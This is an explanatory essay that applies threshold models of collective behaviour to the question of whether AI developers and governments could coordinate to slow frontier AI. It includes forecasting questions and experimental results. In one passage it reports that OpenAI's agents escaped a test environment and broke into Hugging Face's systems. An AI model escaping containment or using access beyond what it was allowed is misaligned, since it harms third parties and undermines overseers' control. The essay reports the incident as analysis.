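# How to judge whether a coalition to slow frontier AI is near its threshold

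## How thresholds decide whether a coalition forms

A coalition to slow frontier AI is a group of actors, mainly AI companies and governments, whose joint action would slow the progress of the most capable AI systems. The most important companies are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. They could pause, which means they would stop training or developing AI above some level for a time. Or they could pace themselves, limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping.

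Until the summer of 2026, most of the people calling for a slowdown in frontier AI were outside the industry. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that design their own successors, that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. In July, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Neither document obliges anyone to slow down now. Whether such statements bring a real slowdown closer depends on how much each actor's willingness to slow down is affected by what it expects the others to do. Sociologists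 have had a model of this kind of dependence since the 1970s.

### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. Someone who badly wants a riot and has little fear of arrest may have a threshold of 0 and will break a window alone. A respectable citizen's threshold may be 80 or 90. The threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. The drawbacks shrink as the crowd grows, because each rioter is less likely to be arrested.

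Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person at 1 to join, two are enough for the person at 2, and the riot spreads until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person at 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else joins because nobody will follow a single rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens looking on while a troublemaker broke a window.

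It is therefore risky to infer attitudes from outcomes, as a failed call for an AI pause illustrates. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to large training runs. It drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to the fact that no company could be confident the others would follow. That may be right, but companies with no interest in slowing down would have behaved the same way. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the extreme case of a group in which everybody has a threshold of 1 and nobody has a threshold of 0. Its members are far more willing to riot than Granovetter's first crowd, but no riot starts because each of them needs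 someone else to go first.

Luck matters too. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 formed at random from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent. Everyone in a crowd with exactly that spread would riot, but he calculated that slightly more than half of the random crowds would produce one rioter or none.

### Stable and unstable levels

The general form needs one function. Let F(x) be the share of actors whose threshold is at most x. If a share r(t) takes part in one period and everyone can see it, the share taking part in the next is

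r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

Participation stops changing when this rule returns the number it started from, so it can settle only where F(x) = x, which on a graph is where the curve F meets the 45-degree line. People in Granovetter's riot react to the participation they see, but a company usually has to decide whether to slow before it can see what its rivals will do. For a slowdown, x is therefore better understood as the participation an actor expects.

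Most realistic distributions of thresholds give more than one solution. If thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, F(x) = x has solutions at about 1 percent, about 14 percent and almost 100 percent. Suppose people expect 13 percent to take part. Only 11.5 percent have thresholds that low, so people lower their expectation to 11.5 percent. Then 9 percent turn up, then 5, then 2, and participation settles near 1 percent. If people start by expecting 16 percent, 18 percent turn up, then 25, then 52, then nearly everyone.

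The solutions at 1 and at nearly 100 are stable, so participation returns to them after a small disturbance. The solution at 14 is unstable. It can hold in principle, but any error in either direction grows, because just above it more actors join than the others expected and just below it fewer do. On a graph, F crosses the 45-degree line from below at the unstable point and from above at the stable ones. The unstable solution is the tipping point, the level of expected participation above which participation keeps growing and below which it keeps shrinking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the phrase more loosely when it declared in the summer of 2026 that momentum had reached "a historic tipping point". Momentum can build for a long time below the unstable solution and then fade.

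Expectations can jump over the tipping point, but the tipping point can also move. Granovetter kept the mean threshold at 25 and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation rose, the settled number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. At that value, the low stable solution and the tipping point meet and disappear, so nothing holds the crowd at the low level. The average person was no more willing to riot, but a few more people had low thresholds, enough to carry the process past the point where it used to stall.

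This is a problem for forecasters because even the best survey of average willingness would have shown no difference between a crowd with six rioters and a crowd with almost a hundred.

### Private and public preferences

People in Granovetter's crowd can see what the others are doing, but in politics and in companies people often hide what they want. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran built a threshold model around that fact. He distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from their public preference, the position they convey to others. What people say in public depends on reputation and integrity. Supporting either side brings reputational rewards, which grow with the share of people already on that side. Integrity here means the discomfort of professing something one does not believe. A person who privately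 wants change will keep backing the status quo until enough others have switched that the reputational loss from switching is smaller than this discomfort. That switching point is the person's threshold, and the people with the strongest private wish for change reach it first.

Kuran describes two societies that look identical from outside. In both, nobody publicly supports the opposition, and that level is stable. In the first, the tipping point is 50 percent, meaning that people would have to believe half of them backed the opposition before support began to grow by itself. It would then settle at 80 percent. In the second, the tipping point is 20 percent and support would grow to 100 percent. Kuran calls this hidden potential for support to grow a "latent bandwagon", and it explains why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In 1991 Kuran extended the argument to the communist governments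 of Eastern Europe.

Private conviction alone does not set off the change. In another of Kuran's cases, a fifth of the population sides wholly with the opposition in private, yet public support stays at zero because each of them would be speaking up alone. In some societies, zero is the only solution, so even a dramatic shift in expectations starts nothing lasting. A society with wide hidden support for the opposition may therefore be close to a tipping point, far from one, or have none at all.

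AI companies show some sign of the same gap. On the day "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, a copy of its signatory list posted online (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Close to a quarter were willing to be counted but not named. People have many reasons for anonymity, and the list doesn't show how many colleagues agreed but did not sign. A company may also claim to be more willing to slow than it is, if the claim is easy to make and looks responsible.

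Hidden support matters because actors respond to what they believe about each other. Granovetter describes cases in which many thresholds have already been passed, but the remaining actors stay put because those who have acted, or would act, keep quiet about it. Even if each actor learns the truth privately, that may not be enough. Suppose two developers would each slow if the other did, and each has privately discovered this about the other. The first may still carry on because it does not know whether the second has discovered its willingness. If the second has not, it will expect to be alone and carry on, leaving the first to slow alone. Common knowledge removes this worry, because everyone knows the fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. A public declaration can create common knowledge if each company sees the other hear it, whereas a confidential poll cannot, even if it carries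 the same information. This is one reason why announcements can themselves change the outcome. Common knowledge of willingness makes a joint slowdown possible but does not guarantee it, because both developers carrying on is also a stable outcome.

How much actors know about the state of the whole system also affects how often cascades happen. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* turned Kuran's theory into a computer simulation, varied how much citizens knew, and reproduced the pattern of rare but sweeping cascades.

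### How far AI developers fit the model

The case for applying thresholds to frontier developers rests on competition. A company that slows alone loses revenue, staff and its place at the frontier, and may improve safety very little, since its rivals go on building the same systems. Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Felstead quotes, that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" and that letting the least cautious companies catch up could leave everyone less safe. The employees' statement refers to "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow unilaterally. As more rivals slow, a company loses less by joining them and the joint effort achieves more, and these two effects together produce a threshold.

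Commentators often call this a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A developer in that position has no threshold, because it would continue however many rivals stopped. If all developers were in that position, there would be no tipping point. Anthropic's conditional statement, if sincere, implies that it does have a threshold, though a high one. Whether a developer has a threshold depends largely on what it could gain by racing ahead once the others had stopped. Felstead thinks the incentives to do so are huge. Verification would weaken them, because rivals who could see a breach would soon resume development.

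An actor may also join at one level of participation and leave at a higher one. Granovetter allowed for a rioter who joins when half the crowd has, but leaves when nearly everyone has joined, for fear of official reprisals. Similarly, a developer might join a slowdown once half its rivals had, then be tempted to leave when nearly all had joined, because it would gain the most from being the only one still racing. With such actors, participation may never settle at a stable level.

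The small number of developers is a more serious difficulty. Granovetter modeled 100 people and Kuran a whole society, while a slowdown might need the participation of ten developers or fewer. Macy and Evtushenko tested the effect of group size by simulating many randomly composed groups, in which people had thresholds averaging a quarter of the group and made slightly erratic decisions. In groups of 1,000, everyone quickly joined every time. In groups of 10, the share who had joined still varied widely between groups after 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, because individual quirks average out only in large groups. The thousands of people who work at AI companies may behave a little like Granovetter's crowd, but a forecaster has to assess the companies themselves one by one.

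A small group whose members each demand broad participation can also be unable to build a coalition one member at a time. Suppose five developers matter, and each will slow only if the other four do. Even a developer that expects three rivals to slow won't join them. The only stable outcomes are that none slow or all five do, so to get from none to five, they have to move together.

The five also don't count equally. Kuran's model gives people different weights, so a small but influential group can carry a revolution, but it assumes that even the most influential person is too minor to affect the result and so ignores that effect when choosing. A leading developer, by contrast, may be a pivotal actor, meaning that the slowdown would fail without it or that its joining would bring in others, and it will probably know this. Xue's *Collective Behavior with Endogenous Thresholds* reworks Granovetter's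 model for strategic actors and finds that they have an extra reason to join, because joining can encourage others to follow. The result also becomes sensitive to timing and to whether actors can reverse their decisions. A large developer might therefore slow down earlier than its losses alone would suggest, if it believed that others were watching and close to following.

Companies can also talk to each other, which people in a square mostly cannot. Five developers who will each pause only if all do could sign a contract that takes effect once all five have signed. American antitrust law is an obstacle, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. A court might treat a joint pause as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which is normally illegal whatever the motive. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk. But the features that Felstead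 says might make a joint pause work, which are commitment, verification and penalties for defection, also prove that an agreement exists. For now, the law pushes American developers towards the situation Granovetter described, in which each watches the others and guesses what they will do.

A government could change that situation with a statute requiring every developer to stop at some level of capability. This would remove most of the antitrust problem and much of the guessing, at least among companies under that government's law. But governments face a similar threshold problem with each other, and the United States and China may be the only two members who matter. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Anthropic's conditions for a real pause include agreement across several countries, most notably those two. American developers and officials fear that slowing alone would give China the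 lead.

Finally, developers sometimes slow down for reasons that have nothing to do with thresholds. Granovetter borrowed Max Weber's example of people on a street who all open their umbrellas at once, usually in response to the rain and not to each other. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It did not wait for rivals to pause too. If two or three other developers had suffered similar incidents that month and also paused, it would have looked like a coalition was forming, but the pauses might have ended as soon as each developer fixed its own problem.

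The number of actors already taking part is therefore a poor guide to how close a coalition is to forming. In the altered square, with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, one person riots and the rest look on. If the people there came to expect two rioters, three would riot, then four, and eventually all 100. Another square, with one instigator and 99 people who each have a threshold of 60, also has one rioter, but it would still have only one if people there came to expect two. An indicator is useful to the extent that it helps tell these two squares apart, by showing how many actors would join if they expected slightly more of the others to take part.

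## Specify the coalition, the action and the number needed

Everyone in Granovetter's square knows who is in the crowd and what it means to join, but there is no such agreement about who belongs to a coalition to slow AI or what joining it involves. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run, and OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to their systems' capabilities. One observer could count both companies as members of the coalition. Another could count only Anthropic, because OpenAI had only made a proposal. A stricter observer could count neither, because research continued at both companies. If these observers disagreed about whether the coalition was near its threshold, no later event could settle the question.

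The claim becomes testable once it specifies the members, the least they must do, and how many of them are enough. These choices depend on one another. Three companies may be enough for a one-month delay but far too few for a two-year pause.

### Schelling's minimum coalition

The number of participants needed to slow the frontier may differ from the number needed to leave the participants better off, and both may differ from the number needed to draw in everyone else, which is the tipping point. The economist Thomas Schelling studied the second number in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Many hockey players then skated bareheaded, though they might have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear a helmet. Schelling asked how small a group could be for its members to gain by restraining themselves while everyone outside carried on as before, and he called that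 size k.

In an example with five equal developers, each loses 3 units of profit and position by slowing down, and each one that slows reduces the risk to all five by an amount worth 1 unit to each. If m developers slow, each of them ends up with m − 3, compared with 0 if nobody slows. A developer slowing alone has a net loss of 2. Three together break even, and four gain 1 each, so the number needed, k, is 4. In general, if each participant loses c by slowing and brings every developer a benefit of b, k is the smallest whole number greater than c/b.

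The fifth developer, which kept racing, gains 4. Any of the other four could raise its own gain from 1 to 3 by leaving. Because this is a strict prisoner's dilemma, the coalition will not grow by itself. Its four members would still benefit if a contract or a law held it together. A forecaster who knows k can identify which coalitions could leave their members better off, but not whether any of them will form.

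A milder action does not necessarily have a smaller k, because k depends on the ratio between what developers give up and what the action achieves, and a milder action reduces both. Real developers are also unequal, so the threshold must specify which developers join, not just how many. If the risk falls only when the three fastest companies all slow, a coalition of two of them and ten small companies does not reduce it.

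### Four coalitions

The smallest coalition worth forecasting is the leading US developers, at least Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three are needed because they are so close together. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei thinks American frontier companies are usually within a few months of one another and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If those gaps are right, a longer slowdown needs more members. Three companies might slow frontier progress for a few months. After that, an American company that started a little behind, perhaps Meta, could catch up, and after a year or so a Chinese company could too. The gaps would last longer if the followers advance partly by copying the leaders. The number needed is therefore unknown, but it is unlikely to be below three for any slowdown.

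Adding the US government to the coalition could change whose agreement is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the government to be able to block both the commercial release and the internal training or use of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk. If it had that power, a reluctant developer's refusal would no longer prevent a slowdown. The pivotal actors would then be those who can use the power, meaning the president and an agency if existing law is sufficient, and Congress as well if it is not. "The government" is therefore too vague for a forecast. Whether it has joined also depends on the action. The White House's accord with the industry, which favors embedded evaluators, would count as joining a coalition for embedded evaluators but not one for a pause.

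A coalition of the United States and China has two members and needs both. People disagree about whether a slowdown needs this coalition. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires China. Amodei also wants coordination with China, alongside continued export controls, but Lifland reads Amodei's essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough. The answer depends mainly on how long safety research needs. Someone who thinks it needs one year and someone who thinks it needs ten will disagree about how close the same companies are to the threshold, because they have different coalitions in mind.

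A legislative majority is the only coalition whose required number is set by law. A bill needs 218 votes in the House of Representatives if all 435 members vote. In the Senate, it usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate, then a simple majority to pass. It also needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The pivotal actors are the leaders who decide which bills reach a vote, the senators most likely to cast the sixtieth vote, and the president. Schelling's minimum is unusually sharp here, because a bill that stalls with 59 votes to end debate doesn't change how AI companies behave.

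That number applies to a specific bill. A bill that slows AI may also include preemption, which stops states from passing their own rules, and a legislator may support one part and reject the other. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees and would accept only very narrow preemption. Both could therefore favor a slowdown but oppose a bill that combines it with broad preemption. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. The new Congress will need the same 218 and 60 votes, but from a different set of members.

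### What the members must do

The table lists the actions under discussion, from inspection to prohibition, roughly in order of how much they slow progress.

| Action | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Nothing, unless their findings lead someone to stop it | All training and research |
| Delayed training run | One large run, for a set time | Other research, smaller runs, further training of existing models |
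| Waiting period | Use of the newest model for AI research, for a set number of days | Research with older models, and training |
| Cap on research compute | Experiments that need more computing power than the cap allows | Research below the cap, and sales of existing models |
| Pause | Training or development above some level, for a time | Work below that level |
| Ban | The same, with no end date | Work below that level |

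The order can vary, since a generous compute cap could slow progress less than a long waiting period. Evaluators come first because they don't directly slow progress, though they could make every other action easier to verify.

Anthropic has taken several of the milder steps. It had already begun working with embedded evaluators, who get roughly the same access as employees. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied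 by January.

When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research on making later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better successors. Amodei proposed legislation with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Reuters saw the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic, though Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause keeps a model from most customers but does not by itself stop Anthropic from using it in research.

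Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues while the run waits. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The delay therefore ranks below at least one step that sounds smaller, although Amodei called it "very substantial" for a race this close.

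The group estimated how much waiting periods would delay two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research. The second, which comes later, is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the first milestone by a median of about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These delays can accumulate because the wait recurs with every new model, whereas the postponed run causes only one delay.

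These medians come from wide distributions, and the figures for the longer wait depend on what Lifland calls a generous assumption, that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A company that applied the wait only to its major models would slow less. But even large errors in these figures would not change the main result, that the number of weeks in an announcement is a poor measure of how much the wait slows progress.

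Outsiders also have trouble telling what a developer is holding back when it delays. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news service, points out that Anthropic already has three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished some pretraining and be moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a sham. The embedded evaluators might be able to settle this if they are free to publish their findings.

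A forecast that asks whether AI progress "slows" will also produce a dispute about the baseline, so it is safer to ask whether named companies take a specific action. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. A company in that position could slow by a quarter and still be improving its models one and a half times as fast as the year before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that first called for slowing, Amodei (2026) conceded that progress would still seem fast.

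Anthropic took these steps without waiting for its rivals. If it expects to be better off taking them alone than if nobody took them, its minimum coalition for these steps is one. Amodei describes how acting alone could benefit Anthropic. Recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then become interested in the practice. Anthropic's willingness to take these steps alone is weak evidence of how many companies would have to join before it accepted a pause, which Amodei still calls "infeasible and undesirable".

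### Limits on capability

A proposal from OpenAI's leaders does not fit neatly into the table. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each one, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

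Nobody can place a proposed limit in the order of actions without knowing its level. A limit that no company will reach for three years slows nothing until then, while one just above today's best models would amount to a pause on some kinds of training.

OpenAI favors perplexity as a measure. As a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower values. On November 22, Pachocki had suggested that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone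 in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered this a real sacrifice for the company because competitors can see where it stands.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining, in reinforcement learning, where the model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*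 (2026) gives a worse case from Kaplan's data. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing how they train so that the loss gets worse but the model does not. A cap on pretraining would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

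Loss per token is also hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 700 on the same passage. If the first splits it into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5. The second model would look much closer to the limit although it predicts the passage no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove most of this distortion, provided that developers also agreed on the text.

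How much such a cap would slow progress is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of those models (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If that held for the leading companies, a cap could cut the speed of progress by about half at most. The reduction might be smaller, because a cap would push more effort into methods it doesn't restrict.

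Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to pace the frontier, but only one of them proposes a cap on perplexity alone. The other wants further measures alongside the cap. Counting both as members of a coalition for the cap alone, because both use the word "pace", would make the coalition seem much closer to its threshold than it is.

### A model question

A good question starts with an action strong enough to matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60-day wait would slow AI progress by months, while delaying a single run would slow it by days. Sixty days is also the low end of the range Amodei recommended. The three leading developers are easy to name and check, and requiring all three to act avoids a dispute about which of them was pivotal.

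The same form works for the other coalitions. For the United States and China, the source could be an agreement that both governments have published. For Congress, it could be the official record of enacted laws. It also helps to forecast several versions that differ only in the length of the wait. Any rule that satisfies the 60-day version also satisfies the 14-day version, so a forecaster who gives the 60-day version a higher probability has made a mistake.

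> On December 31, 2027, will Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a rule in force against using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models for at least 60 days after the new model's training ends?

A frontier model here is one that its developer describes as more capable than all the developer's earlier models. The answer is yes if each company has stated on its official website that the rule is in force and has been for at least 30 days, or if a federal law or regulation has imposed such a rule on all three for that long. The companies may adopt the rule jointly or separately. A promise to adopt it if rivals do counts as no, and so does a halt that lasts only until a company has fixed a particular fault. The answer is also no if an embedded evaluator has published a finding that a company broke the rule during those 30 days, or if any of the three companies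 has published nothing by the closing date.

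## What makes an observable informative about hidden thresholds

The two squares with one rioter each showed that a count of participants does not reveal how many thresholds lie just above it. With larger numbers, we can measure how much other evidence would help.

Suppose two populations of 100 people each have 30 participants, whose thresholds run from 0 to 29. In the first population, ten people have a threshold of 31, ten have 32, and so on up to 35, and the last 20 have a threshold of 60. In the second, the other 70 people all have thresholds of at least 50. If everyone comes to expect 31 participants, 40 people in the first population take part, then 80, then all 100. In the second, the same 30 take part, and nobody new would join until people expected at least 50.

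The history of the count doesn't distinguish the two populations either, because both could have grown to 30 by the same steps on the same dates. A fast rise shows that many thresholds lay close together below 30, but a forecaster who extrapolates it assumes that the thresholds above 30 are just as close.

### The likelihood ratio

To distinguish the two populations, a forecaster needs an observation that is more probable in one than in the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the coalition is near its tipping point, divided by its probability if the coalition is not. The count of 30 has a ratio of 1, because both populations were certain to produce it.

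Suppose the forecaster instead picks one of the 70 non-participants at random and asks whether that person would join if 35 others had. The true answer is yes for 50 of the 70 in the first population and for none in the second. If one person in five gives the wrong answer, the chance of hearing yes is 63 percent in the first population and 20 percent in the second, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. A forecaster who initially gave the first population a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, would multiply those odds by 3.1 after a yes and arrive at 26 percent. A no has a likelihood ratio of 0.46 and would lower the probability from 10 percent to 5 percent.

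The absence of an event is also an observation, and how much it reveals depends on the circumstances. Pepinsky, a political scientist, describes a model of financial crises in which investors know their own tolerance for risk but not each other's. The better the economy is doing, the less the absence of a crisis reveals about whether one is coming. Similarly, a quiet month in which no AI company slows down is weak evidence about their thresholds. If none slows down after a serious accident, the evidence is stronger, because a company close to its threshold would probably have done so.

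"Near" also needs a time limit. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) argue in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a study of warnings about climate tipping points, that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction that has no timescale. For the question about a 60-day wait, "near" could mean that if one more of the three companies adopted the rule, the rest would follow by the end of 2027. Du Plessis and colleagues add that the value of a warning depends on how much harm false alarms and misses would do. Someone deciding whether to draft a model law in advance can act on weaker evidence than someone deciding whether to stake a company's strategy on the coalition.

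### Five tests for an indicator

Nobody can look up these probabilities for a real company, but five tests help to judge how far apart they are.

An act is better evidence that the coalition is near its threshold if a company that doesn't intend to slow down would lose something by doing it. Executives who will never slow down can still praise the idea. If such praise has a probability of 90 percent when the coalition is near its threshold and 75 percent when it is not, its likelihood ratio is only 1.2. An act that loses revenue or reveals valuable secrets has a higher ratio, because a company that didn't mean it would rarely accept the loss. Postponing a training run is weak evidence if the company lacked the chips to start it anyway, because the company loses nothing by presenting the delay as restraint.

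An observable is more informative if it reveals the conditions under which a company would slow down. A company that slows down shows only that its threshold is no higher than the participation it already expects. A promise to slow down if two named rivals do gives forecasters information they lack, about a threshold that participation has not reached. Unfortunately, companies usually give up little by making such promises until the rivals act, so the indicators that best reveal a company's conditions are often poor evidence of what it will sacrifice. An assurance contract, which binds its signers only if enough others sign, can be good evidence of both.

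Evidence about the three companies in the model question has to come from people who can decide for them, or from people whose departure or refusal to work would force a decision. An activist on hunger strike outside a company's office makes an extreme sacrifice, but the strike may be just as probable whether or not the company's board is close to agreeing.

**Independence.** If one chief executive calls for a slowdown and reporters press the others for a response, the others will probably make statements whatever their companies intend, so those statements reveal little about their intentions. Signals can also share a cause. After a security breach at one company, all its rivals might announce reviews within a week, and a forecaster who treated each announcement as fresh evidence would count the breach several times. When several ratios are combined into one estimate, sources that share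 some of their evidence need a partial discount.

**Inflation.** If campaigners can produce an observation at will, it becomes as common far from the threshold as near it. They have a motive to inflate signs of support, because people who expect higher participation are more likely to join. Publicity alone can multiply signatures on an open web form, so they are easier to inflate than the number of frontier developers with a rule in force. An indicator can also become less informative once campaigners learn that forecasters are watching it.

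Failing one of these tests badly can bring the ratio down to 1, however well the indicator does on the others, so the results can't be added up into a score out of five.

### Experiments with known incentives

In a laboratory, researchers can set the incentives that produce people's thresholds and test whether the theory predicts what happens. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, did this with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them groups of 20. In every round, each student met a random partner and both chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Partners who chose different colors each paid a penalty, which was larger for someone whose choice was rare in the group, so the first people to abandon blue paid the most.

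Preferences then began to shift. In each round, anyone who still earned more from blue had a 10 percent chance of switching permanently to earning more from green, according to *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson, 2021), a commentary on the experiment. The students knew how this worked. Eventually everyone would have been better off if the whole group had moved to green.

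In the researchers' model, a person who prefers green switches once the share of others who have switched reaches

f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p.

Here b is the extra reward for choosing the color one prefers, p is the largest possible penalty, and γ is how many rounds sooner the person thinks the group will change if they switch now. Someone who expects to make no difference has γ = 0 and a threshold of 0.5 − 0.5b/p. Andreoni and colleagues call this value the group's tipping threshold, because once participation reaches it, even people who expect to make no difference switch.

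If b is 14 percent of p, the tipping threshold is 43 percent. By the formula, a person will go first only if they expect this to bring the change forward by more than six rounds. If b is 40 percent of p, the threshold is 30 percent and an expected gain of one and a half rounds is enough, so many more people are willing to start. For plausible beliefs, the model predicts that nearly all groups will change when the threshold is below about 35 percent, and that the probability of change quickly drops to zero above that level.

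| What the researchers varied | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher reward for the preferred color | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| A poll on preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
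| A reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Immediate feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model predicted the outcome correctly in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. It also did well when the researchers fitted it to some conditions and used it to predict others. This is good evidence that threshold models can forecast sudden change when the forecaster knows the incentives. Andreoni and colleagues knew b and p because they had chosen them, but nobody has measured either for an AI company.

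Nearly all members of the baseline groups came to prefer green, but VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a column on the study, reports that the share choosing green never exceeded 20 percent. An observer who saw only the choices would have concluded that most people were content with blue.

In the poll condition, the students said which color they preferred in round 14, and everyone saw the result immediately. At a 10 percent chance per round, about three-quarters of them would have preferred green by then. The poll changed no reward or penalty, yet five of the six groups moved to green. The students already knew how preferences were shifting and could have worked out roughly what the poll would find, so it probably worked mainly by creating common knowledge, since each student now knew that all the others had seen the same majority. This makes forecasting harder,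 because two groups with the same incentives and the same count in round 13 could end up at opposite extremes depending on whether somebody held a poll.

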